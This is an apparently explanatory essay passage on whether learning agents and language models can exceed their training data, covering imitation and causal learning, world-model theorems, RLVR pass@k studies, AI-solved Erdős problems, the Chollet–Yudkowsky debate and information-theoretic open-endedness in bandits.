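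An experiment tested the argument on systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal connections in every episode. The agent learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. In all of these records, D had no direct or indirect effect on E. In the test, E depended mainly on D or on a causal chain through D, and the agent had to raise E as far as possible. It first experimented and then earned close to the highest possible reward. It matched the expert's choices significantly more often than several simple rules did, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value of E or relying on correlations. In follow-up tests, the agent had to intervene in the system, not just observe it, to succeed.

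The agent could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert experimented only on those. When the agent saw new combinations of five relevant variables, it quickly learned to test each of them once and not test the others.

Explanations in words helped with harder tasks. In one set of environments, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the reward depended on picking the object that was unique in one of these attributes. The agent could change objects with a "magic wand" to find out which attribute counted. Agents learned to do this more readily if they also learned to predict explanations of the results. In another test, the rewarded object was unique in all three attributes, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which one mattered. Agents whose explanations mentioned shape later chose by shape. The explanations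 were extra data that gave agents information missing from the rewards.

The researchers also gave a text version of the wand task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. The model succeeded on problems that depended on the third property only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

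These results don't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the records included interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a language model's training text contains many such records, including scientific articles and descriptions of people debugging programs.

But the records have to show the experiments. Suppose an expert already knows the combination of every lock she opens. Her records show her pressing the right buttons each time, and an agent that imitates them will press buttons just as confidently on a new lock, without ever learning from a failure. Lampinen and colleagues quote earlier work by Pedro Ortega and others, which makes the similar point that an agent can't, in general, learn to imitate an expert from demonstrations alone if something the agent can't see influenced the expert's choices. They also cite a study in which pure imitation did poorly on a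 causal learning task. A method that also used rewards did somewhat better, but only when the researchers forced it to explore.

The systems in these tests were also small, and the agents always had the right experiments available. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also train by acting to develop more reliable strategies. Records of other locks might teach a passive learner to remember which buttons worked, but even a perfect one would have to press the buttons on a new lock to learn its combination.

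### What a capable agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that can reach a wide range of long-term goals must have learned a world model, not only what to do in each situation. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

In their setting, a goal is a series of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such series. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who can observe how such an agent acts on different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of

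|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose you want to find out how often a lever works. You can have the agent choose between getting the lever to work at least r times in 100 pulls and getting it to work fewer than r times, and signal its choice with its first action. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice switches when r is about 70, the lever works about 70% of the time.

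For an event with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.075. If the goals have up to 10,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.022 even for an agent with a failure rate of 90%. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound with 101 steps and a failure rate of 10% is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about the event. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

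This puts a lower limit on the agent's complexity. The same short procedure extracts the model from every agent that meets the conditions, so by the bound on K(f(x)), the agent's shortest description can't be much shorter than the model's. An agent that can reach many long-term goals in a complicated environment must therefore be complicated too. The limit is low for Go because the rules that determine the next position are short.

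The theorem doesn't require the agent to have learned its model by acting. In the paper's experiment, the agents learned from records of random actions in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with longer records managed longer goals, and the extracted models were more accurate. This was true on average, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. Records of random actions were evidently good enough for such a small environment, but they would be a poor way to learn about the 20-step lock.

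If the available data don't contain enough information to build an accurate model of the environment, then by the data-processing inequality, no policy the agent learns from those data contains enough either. The theorem then implies that the agent can't be reliable across a wide range of long-term goals. It may still do well at particular tasks. For example, a record of one successful attempt can be enough to open a particular lock. Richens and colleagues conclude that when nobody can feasibly model an environment beforehand, agents will need to do some learning during use, and that how fast they can interact with the environment will limit this learning.

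An agent that has to cope with changes to the environment needs to know more. In the maze with the lamp, an agent can pursue many goals without knowing whether the lamp follows the cheese or the cheese follows the lamp, as long as everything works as before. If somebody starts to turn the lamp by hand, it matters which one follows the other. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. The newer theorem covers only environments that stay the same and that the agent can observe completely. Richens and colleagues think the constraints are probably even stronger when part of the environment is hidden, but they leave open what an agent would then have to learn.

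## Does reinforcement learning take a language model beyond its training text?

Language models can also learn by acting. A model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the result becomes training data that depends on what the model wrote. Many developers add this reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text. Researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only helps it find solutions more quickly that it could already produce. Showing that a model outperforms the people who wrote its data wouldn't settle the question, because imitation alone can achieve that.

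### Training on checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), every problem comes with a way to check the answer, such as a known numerical result or a set of tests that a program has to pass. The model samples several answers to each problem. The checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the weight of answer i is

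Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r))/std(r),

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are over all the answers to the same problem. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so its success rate on a problem is never exactly zero. But a rate of one in a million is close to zero in practice. If training samples eight answers each time such a problem comes up, the problem would have to come up about 125,000 times, on average, to produce one correct answer.

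### Counting what a model can reach

The usual measure in this debate is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer is right with probability s, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. If training raises the success rate to 80%, pass@1 rises by 75 percentage points, but pass@100 rises by less than one. The trained model is far more useful, but someone could already have solved the problem by drawing and checking 100 answers from the untrained model. If the success rate is zero, pass@k is zero for every k.

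Researchers average pass@k over many problems, and this average can fall while the model improves on single attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

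Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models trained with RLVR to the same models before that training (the base models). The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On all six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models solved more once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with images.

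The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
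| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Each step used 128 problems with eight answers each, so the checker gave about 460,000 verdicts in the whole run. Each verdict carries at most 1 bit, so together they carried at most 58 kilobytes. This was enough to nearly triple the model's accuracy on new problems, presumably because the model already had most of what it needed to solve them.

Training does not always lower pass@k at large k. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, the same model's pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% in the first 150 steps and only later fell below its starting level. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three of the trained models also scored slightly higher than the base model on the 821 new problems at k = 256. A model can evidently become more reliable without losing coverage, at least early in training.

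Lucky guesses are a more serious difficulty. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the base model still caught up with the trained one. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model solved seven of these and gave sound reasoning at least once for five, with one unclear case. The trained model solved six and gave sound reasoning for four. The numbers are small, but guessing is also a poor explanation for the programming results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

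On the full AIME set, the base model solved 23 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The base model was also quite likely to write the trained model's answers, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

They explain the result by comparing RLVR with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. A language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs than a Go program does, and random text would almost never earn a reward. The model can learn only because its earlier training leads it to write sensible answers, but that training also means it rarely tries anything outside its existing habits. Unlike RLVR, training on text from a stronger model, known as distillation, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model did better than its base model at every k.

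### The invisible leash

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, describe the same constraint more formally. Many forms of RLVR reward right answers but also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. If q is the base model's probability for an answer y and π is the trained model's, training maximises the average of

R(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/q(y)),

where R is the reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best solution gives every answer a probability proportional to q(y) × exp(βR(y)), so it multiplies the odds of success by exp(β). If this factor is 100, a success rate of 5% becomes 84%, one in a million becomes one in 10,000, and zero remains zero.

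This formula allows large gains on rare successes. If the developers then treat the trained model as the new base model and train again, the probability of the one-in-a-million answer rises to about 1%. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, uses resets of this kind and other measures that keep the model exploring during an unusually long training run. The opposing view, as Wu and colleagues summarise it, is that base models catch up mainly in fields they already know well, and that RLVR can substantially expand what a model can do in other fields.

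*The Invisible Leash?*, which shares four of *ProRL*'s eight authors, retests the ProRL models, which have 1.5 billion parameters and started from a distilled model. The researchers gave each model up to 8,192 attempts at every mathematics problem and up to 2,048 at problems in science, programming, general knowledge and other fields. Of 3,404 problems, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. The other seven models they tested also lost more problems than they gained, though for some of the larger ones the difference was only a few problems.

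ProRL was much more reliable than the base model on a single attempt. On a hard graph-colouring task, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem. In a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems on one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Part of its advantage in such puzzles may come from formatting, because the base model often wrote its answers in a form that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues changed the instructions and the checker to reduce this problem.

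If chance alone had decided which rare successes turned up, the gains and losses would have been about equal. But some of the losses may be questions the original model got right only by guessing. With 8,192 attempts, random guessing would correctly answer almost any AIME question, and training roughly halved the entropy of ProRL's final answers, so ProRL tried fewer different numbers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that most of their checks cover only the final answer. They also mention a study that counted an answer only if its reasoning was also right, and RLVR looked better by that standard. Guessing can't explain all the losses, though, because the first version of ProRL gained 10 and lost 21 on one set of programming problems, and a working program is hard to produce by guessing.

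The formula doesn't explain the losses either, since under it no success rate ever falls. The losses probably arise because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so strengthening a method that works on some problems can weaken another that a few problems need. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model with RLVR and another to imitate example solutions, using the same problem collection for both. On Minerva, the RLVR model scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% versus 36.0%), but the imitation-trained model scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% versus 55.2%).

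### Learning to combine known skills

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a task designed so that the base model would fail. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name such as "func_16". If one function doubles every letter and another reverses the string, applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc". The model first learned the functions one at a time. The researchers then trained it on pairs of functions with RLVR, telling it only whether its final answer was right, and tested it on combinations of functions left out of the training pairs.

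The trained model solved 64% of the new pairs. Its accuracy also rose on longer chains, which it had never practised, from about 5% to 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. A model trained with RLVR on single functions reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains.

Here the trained model's lead over the base model grew with k. On chains of five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points at k = 1 to about 25 at k = 1,024. Yuan and colleagues take this as clear evidence of a new skill, but it shows only that the base model's success rate was very low, not that it was zero. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 4%, the gap would grow from 4 points at k = 1 to 90 at k = 1,024, and would close only at around k = 50,000. So pass@k cannot sharply distinguish a new ability from one that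 was very unlikely to show. The researchers accept that any reasonable model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts, and chose 1,000 as a practical limit.

The change in the model's errors is more convincing. Before training on pairs, its errors came mostly from ignoring one of the functions or misreading their order. Afterwards it no longer ignored any, and most of its remaining errors were in carrying out a single function. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on problems with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%, although the model had been trained to combine functions only on strings. A model that hadn't first learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

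Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model repeatedly learns to imitate its own correct answers to the same pairs. Accuracy was only 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three. Both methods train the model on its own checked attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that acting is better than reading. RLVR also used wrong answers and updated the model after every 16 problems, and either difference could have affected the results.

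### Later tests of composition

In other experiments too, training models on separate skills was rarely enough for them to combine those skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RLVR on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills but mostly failed on problems that combined two of them. Their scores stayed near zero on most problems that required a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

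Training on combined problems has worked on ordinary mathematics as well as on invented strings. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% under ordinary RLVR, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%. These are averages over eight attempts, and the models without this training already solved many of the chains, so the gains may come entirely from solving the same chains more reliably.

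*Select and Improve* (2026) contains a result that conflicts with the string experiment. The models solved chains of small algebra problems, each using the answer to the one before. When the training before RLVR included two-part chains, RLVR extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without them, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. This may be because the string model practised on pairs, some of which it could already solve, whereas RLVR in the algebra experiment began with chains of at least three parts. A model that almost never completes a chain gets almost no reward to learn from.

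What a model learns also depends on the form of the combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked which kinds of expression a model learned to build in the number game Countdown. The model came to solve problems with more numbers and with arrangements it hadn't seen in training. It learned expressions that split the work evenly before it learned long, lopsided ones, and some of the lopsided ones remained unreliable.

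### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Test problems | Largest k | Lucky guesses | Result at the largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mathematics, code, images | 1,024 | Possible in mathematics, unlikely in code | Base models ahead |
| Wu and colleagues on ProRL | Mathematics, science, code, general knowledge and others | 8,192 | Possible in some fields | 48 problems gained, 175 lost |
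| Yuan and colleagues | Chains of invented functions | 1,024 | Unlikely | Trained model ahead on long chains |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the negative results to tests that left the models too little room to improve. This explains the MATH500 result well, because the base model left only 19 of 500 problems unsolved at k = 256. It explains the olympiad results less well. The base model failed on about 250 of the 821 new problems, and after 450 steps of training the model failed on more.

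Longer training alone doesn't resolve the disagreement. Coverage fell as that run continued, and ProRL's much longer training also ended with more losses than gains. The string experiment differs because its problems get harder in steps. The model sometimes succeeded on pairs, and what it learned from them also applied to longer chains. There may be no similar progression between the olympiad problems a model can solve and those it can't. RLVR can therefore take a model past what its base version could realistically produce, but the evidence for this is strongest where the model can learn the missing step from easier problems.

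Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and usually checked each answer only once, after it was finished. Yue and colleagues suggest that an agent might discover more if it got feedback as it worked and could revise its attempt.

### Solutions that were in nobody's text

The largest models have since solved problems that no person had solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 that he considered significant and difficult, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a program can check the result. The model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

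Four of the first five models solved none of the problems. The fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two, or 3%. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more. Its success rate varied across these attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a solution |
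|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Most of those problems got between two and five attempts, which is too few to show that the model cannot solve them. A model that solves a problem half the time would still fail three attempts in a row one time in eight.

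These solutions can't have come from the training text. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68. By October 29 the number solved had risen to 17, many through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. As with Go, this doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because a proof follows from axioms the model already had.

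It is much harder to say how Astra became able to find them. OpenAI hasn't published a full account of its training, which may have combined mathematical texts, solutions written by people or other models, and reinforcement learning in unknown proportions. Distillation and copied solutions helped smaller models solve more problems, so text could account for part of Astra's ability. During the test, Astra could also run code, use a computer algebra system, delegate work to copies of itself and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It could test partial proofs in Lean and correct them, so some of its success may come from acting during the attempt rather than from anything it learned by acting beforehand.

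OpenAI's own announcements leave out more details. In August 2026, it presented ten mathematical results by its model Astra. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the Lean proofs mean no one has to trust the model, but mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds that OpenAI admitted to failures on other major problems but didn't disclose how many there were, what they cost or how much people had guided the model.

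Separating these influences would require the same kind of comparison that researchers made with the smaller models. Astra's base model would get the same tools, library and budget, and the test would count how many of the 68 problems it solved. Only OpenAI could run that test, and it would need many attempts per problem. Less systematic runs with the finished model had already accounted for most of a $220,000 computing bill that Epoch AI paid.

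## Limits set by a fixed environment and by the agent's size

Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, and a player who makes no mistakes never loses. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, two perfect players always score 0, and neither can do better against the other. A program that stores the right move for every position therefore gains nothing against a perfect opponent from more memory or computing time. It could beat careless opponents more often by learning their habits, but only up to a limit, because against any fixed opponent there is a highest score that any policy can achieve on average.

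Chess and Go also have perfect play, but nobody knows how much better it is than the play of today's programs. Knowing that a limit exists is therefore little help in judging how much an agent can still improve, which depends on how far the agent is from the limit, what it would have to learn to get there, and whether it has room to store what it learns.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the environment as a limit

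In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, argued that no system can make itself arbitrarily intelligent by improving its own mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017).

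Chollet argues that our environment "puts a hard limit on how intelligent any individual can be", even one with a superhuman brain. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it is built to control hands and a mouth. Chollet compares improving the brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which doesn't make the rest of the line work faster. He thinks intelligence can grow only if the mind, the body and the environment develop together.

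He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it has little relevance, because the real world is full of patterns and most of the problems in that average have none. He illustrates this with rules for predicting a biased coin. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a probability of

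(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. If the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the fixed rule after a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the fixed rule never adapts. Encoding the results with its predictions takes about 1.79 bits per flip, whereas the cost under Laplace's rule falls towards 0.37. A person is more general still and would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, from which Laplace's rule learns only that a third of the flips are heads. None of these methods works in every conceivable world, but some work in far more of the worlds we might plausibly live in.

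Yudkowsky also objects that an AI could need some experience without needing so much that it learns slowly. If it took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, its need for experience would hardly hold it back. He adds that an argument against superhuman intelligence should not also rule out the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Both species depend on their environment, but only humans have walked on the Moon.

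His other main example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human Go in three days. This is good evidence that an environment can allow better performance than the best humans have reached. It is weaker evidence about science, because AlphaGo Zero's whole environment was inside the computer, and the cells or materials a program might study would not be. Yudkowsky allows for part of this difference when he imagines researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that AI might then advance only 50 times faster.

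He also accepts that the speed of light and the supply of matter and energy limit what any mind can do. He and Chollet therefore disagree mainly about how high that limit is and how quickly an agent could approach it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position in between. In his Windows on Theory post *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), he agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but not with its title. To settle such a dispute for a particular environment, we would need to measure how much useful information an agent can still get from it.

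### The bit-equivalent

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind for bandits. A bandit is an environment in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, but its choices never change what happens later. The mouse's maze is a bandit if we treat "left" and "right" as the only actions.

Let W again stand for the unknown features of the environment, and A for the action. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is

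B(ρ) = min I(W;A), subject to E[reward of A] ≥ ρ,

where the minimum is over every way of choosing A, including ways that use perfect knowledge of W. Imagine an adviser who can see the cheese and tells the mouse where to go. The bit-equivalent is the least she has to reveal for the mouse to earn ρ on average. A reward of 0.5 takes no information, because the mouse can guess. A reward of 0.75 takes 0.19 bits, which is what the lamp with a three-in-four chance of pointing to the cheese provides. A reward of 0.9 takes 0.53 bits, and a reward of 1 takes 1 bit.

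Zhu and Van Roy judge a learning agent by the bit-equivalent of its expected reward at each step, averaged over the first T steps. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. After twice as many steps, that agent earns rewards that take about twice as much information to reach.

The average can never exceed the information the agent has gained. At each step, the agent chooses its action using only its history, so by the data-processing inequality the action carries no more information about W than the history does. The bit-equivalent is the least information that could earn the same reward, so it is no larger than what the action carries. The history also never loses information as it gets longer. If X_T is the history after T steps, then

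average bit-equivalent ≤ I(X_T;W).

An environment that stops supplying information therefore can't be open-ended. But an environment that keeps supplying information isn't necessarily open-ended, because an agent can gain any amount of information that doesn't help it earn more reward.

### Why ordinary bandits run out

Suppose an agent can choose among eight slot machines. Naming one takes at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so no reward level has a bit-equivalent above 3 bits, even if the agent learns far more about the machines. For example, if each machine has a fixed payout, drawn at random from the real numbers between 0 and 1, a single pull reveals infinitely many digits. But to earn the most, the agent only needs to know which machine pays best.

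Random noise in the rewards usually slows learning as well. Suppose a machine's average payout is uncertain by about as much as a single result varies. If both follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, then T pulls of the machine provide

½ log₂(1 + T)

bits about its average, or about 5 bits after 1,000 pulls and 10 bits after a million. Each additional bit halves the remaining uncertainty and takes about four times as many pulls in total. Zhu and Van Roy prove a similar limit for rewards that depend on d unknown numbers, where the information grows no faster than d log T.

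An environment with infinitely many slot machines still isn't open-ended if the machines' average payouts are independent draws from one distribution. After T pulls, the agent has tried at most T machines, so identifying the best of them takes at most log₂ T bits, which is about 10 bits after 1,000 pulls and 20 after a million. Each further bit of useful information therefore requires twice as many pulls. This is true even if the average payouts follow a bell curve, in which case the best average payout the agent finds can keep rising without limit.

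Zhu and Van Roy also rule out the usual bandits in which similar actions, such as cooking a dish at slightly different temperatures, have similar rewards. An agent can always try to learn in finer detail how reward depends on action, but under the standard assumptions the remaining details become so small that noise hides them, so the agent keeps learning but more and more slowly.

### The insatiable bandit

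Zhu and Van Roy describe an environment they call the insatiable linear bandit. It works like a shop that can stock any finite selection from an endless list of products. Each product changes the daily profit by a fixed amount, positive or negative, drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The shopkeeper sees only the day's total profit, plus random noise.

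An unknown product costs the shop 1 per day on average. Once the shopkeeper knows a product's value, she can stock it only if it is profitable. This is the case for about 16% of products, which earn an average of 0.53 per day. Knowing the value of a random product therefore gains her

φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

per day, where φ(1) is the height of the standard bell curve at 1 and Φ(−1) is the share of the curve below −1. If a single day were enough to find out what a product earns, the test would cost 1 on average and pay for itself in 12 days. After testing 100 products, the shop would earn about 8.3 per day, and there would always be more products to test.

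The slot machines with independent payouts could also yield ever-higher rewards. The difference is that the shop's profits add up across products, and each profitable product takes new information to find. Suppose the shopkeeper stocks n products on average, and her selection carries I units of information about their values. Here the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Without any information, n products would earn −n. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the information can add at most √(2nI), so

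expected profit ≤ −n + √(2nI).

The right-hand side is largest when n = I/2, where it equals I/2. Each unit of expected profit therefore requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. To earn 8.3 per day, the shopkeeper needs at least 24 bits. A list of which of the 100 products are profitable contains about 63 bits, so the minimum required is between 24 and 63 bits.

Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for bandits, fails in this environment. Each day, it draws one possible value for every product from its current beliefs, then acts as if these values were correct. In an ordinary bandit, this makes the agent try uncertain actions often enough to learn about them. Here, every untested product has a 16% chance of a positive draw, so the algorithm would stock infinitely many products, which the rules forbid. Even if the list were cut to 10,000 untested products, the shop would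 stock about 1,600 of them and lose about 1,600 per day, and a longer list would increase the loss.

An agent that considers only the first M products avoids these losses but eventually has nothing left to learn. It has 2^M possible selections, so its bit-equivalent is at most M bits. With M = 100, its expected profit can never exceed about 8.3 per day.

Zhu and Van Roy solve this by letting the list grow. Their agent divides time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. During each period, it uses Thompson sampling on a list whose length is a small, fixed fraction of the period's length. The list never grows so fast that testing new products loses more than the profitable ones earn. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the total reward eventually grows in proportion to T², so the average bit-equivalent grows in proportion to T. They also prove that no agent can make it grow faster.

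The guaranteed rate is very slow. The proof works only if the list contains at most about one product for every 18,000 steps in the period. The slow rate probably reflects the rough bounds in the proof more than the difficulty of the environment. Zhu and Van Roy describe the algorithm as a sanity check and warn that it may be fragile in practice because its schedule must be fixed in advance.

Rewards don't have to grow without limit for an environment to be open-ended. In another version, a daily profit of x becomes a success with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). Reaching a success rate of ρ then takes at least

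2 log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) − 2

bits, which is 4.6 bits for 90%, 11.3 for 99% and 17.9 for 99.9%. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this environment is open-ended, giving the full argument for a version without noise. An agent can therefore keep gaining useful information at a steady rate even though its success rate will never pass 100%.

These results cover only bandits, and Zhu and Van Roy leave environments with changing states or rules to future work. The measure applies to agents that lack facts about their environment, and it doesn't account for the time needed to work out what known facts imply. If it were extended to Go, for example, even perfect play would have a bit-equivalent of zero, because the rules leave no uncertainty about W.

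### Two definitions of open-endedness

The definition by Hughes and colleagues instead requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable for an observer. Let ℓ(t,T) be the expected error when an observer who has seen the first t products predicts product T. Novelty then means that for every t and every later T, there is a still later product T′ with

ℓ(t,T′) > ℓ(t,T).

Learnability means that ℓ(t′,T) < ℓ(t,T) whenever t < t′ < T.

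Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. In one of the paper's examples, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and learnable, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts. As it trains, it plays moves that professionals would consider unlikely. People who study these moves get better at playing against it, but it then finds new policies that beat them. Another of their examples is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities surprised observers for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute the leveling off to limits in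 both the range of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

Zhu and Van Roy object that novelty and learnability don't show whether an agent is becoming more capable. A shopkeeper could decorate her window in ever more elaborate patterns, each building on the last, and satisfy both conditions without selling anything more. Hughes and colleagues have a partial answer, because their observer chooses which features count and could choose only the shop's profits. But the definition would then measure how well the observer predicts profits, not whether they rise, so a shop whose losses grew in surprising but learnable ways would still satisfy the definition.

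The two definitions agree in some cases. Suppose the shopkeeper tests one new product per day, without noise, and keeps every profitable one. Her profits and the information behind them grow steadily. An observer who stopped watching would find each later selection harder to predict, and every extra day of watching would improve the predictions. The definitions disagree about Go, because AlphaGo's play is open-ended for a human observer but AlphaGo gains no information about the rules. Growth in the system's capabilities matters to the argument that superhuman AI must be open-ended, so Zhu and Van Roy's objection is serious. But their measure does not count growth that comes from computation alone.

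### A world larger than the agent

An agent can also stop improving because its memory is full. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty. At first, each article makes later ones easier to understand. But once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule in calculus becomes harder again, even though she has read more. Wikipedia still contains plenty that she doesn't know, but she can't remember it all.

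In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton described this situation in general terms as the big world hypothesis, which says that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent in such a world may be too small to represent the best fixed policy. It may do better by continually adjusting a rough solution to its current circumstances, an approach called tracking.

Suppose a mouse lives in a building with 1,000 of the T-shaped mazes, and in each one the cheese is always in the same place. It does 50 runs in one maze before moving on to the next. An agent that has memorised the answers for 100 mazes and stopped learning earns 1 per run in those and 0.5 in the others, for an average of 0.55. A second agent can remember only one answer but keeps learning. In each maze, it guesses on the first run, remembers what it found and is right on the other 49, so it earns 0.99 on average. An agent with room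 for all 1,000 answers could learn them once, stop learning and earn 1 from then on. Nothing in the building changes, but to the agent with the small memory, the cheese seems to move every 50 runs.

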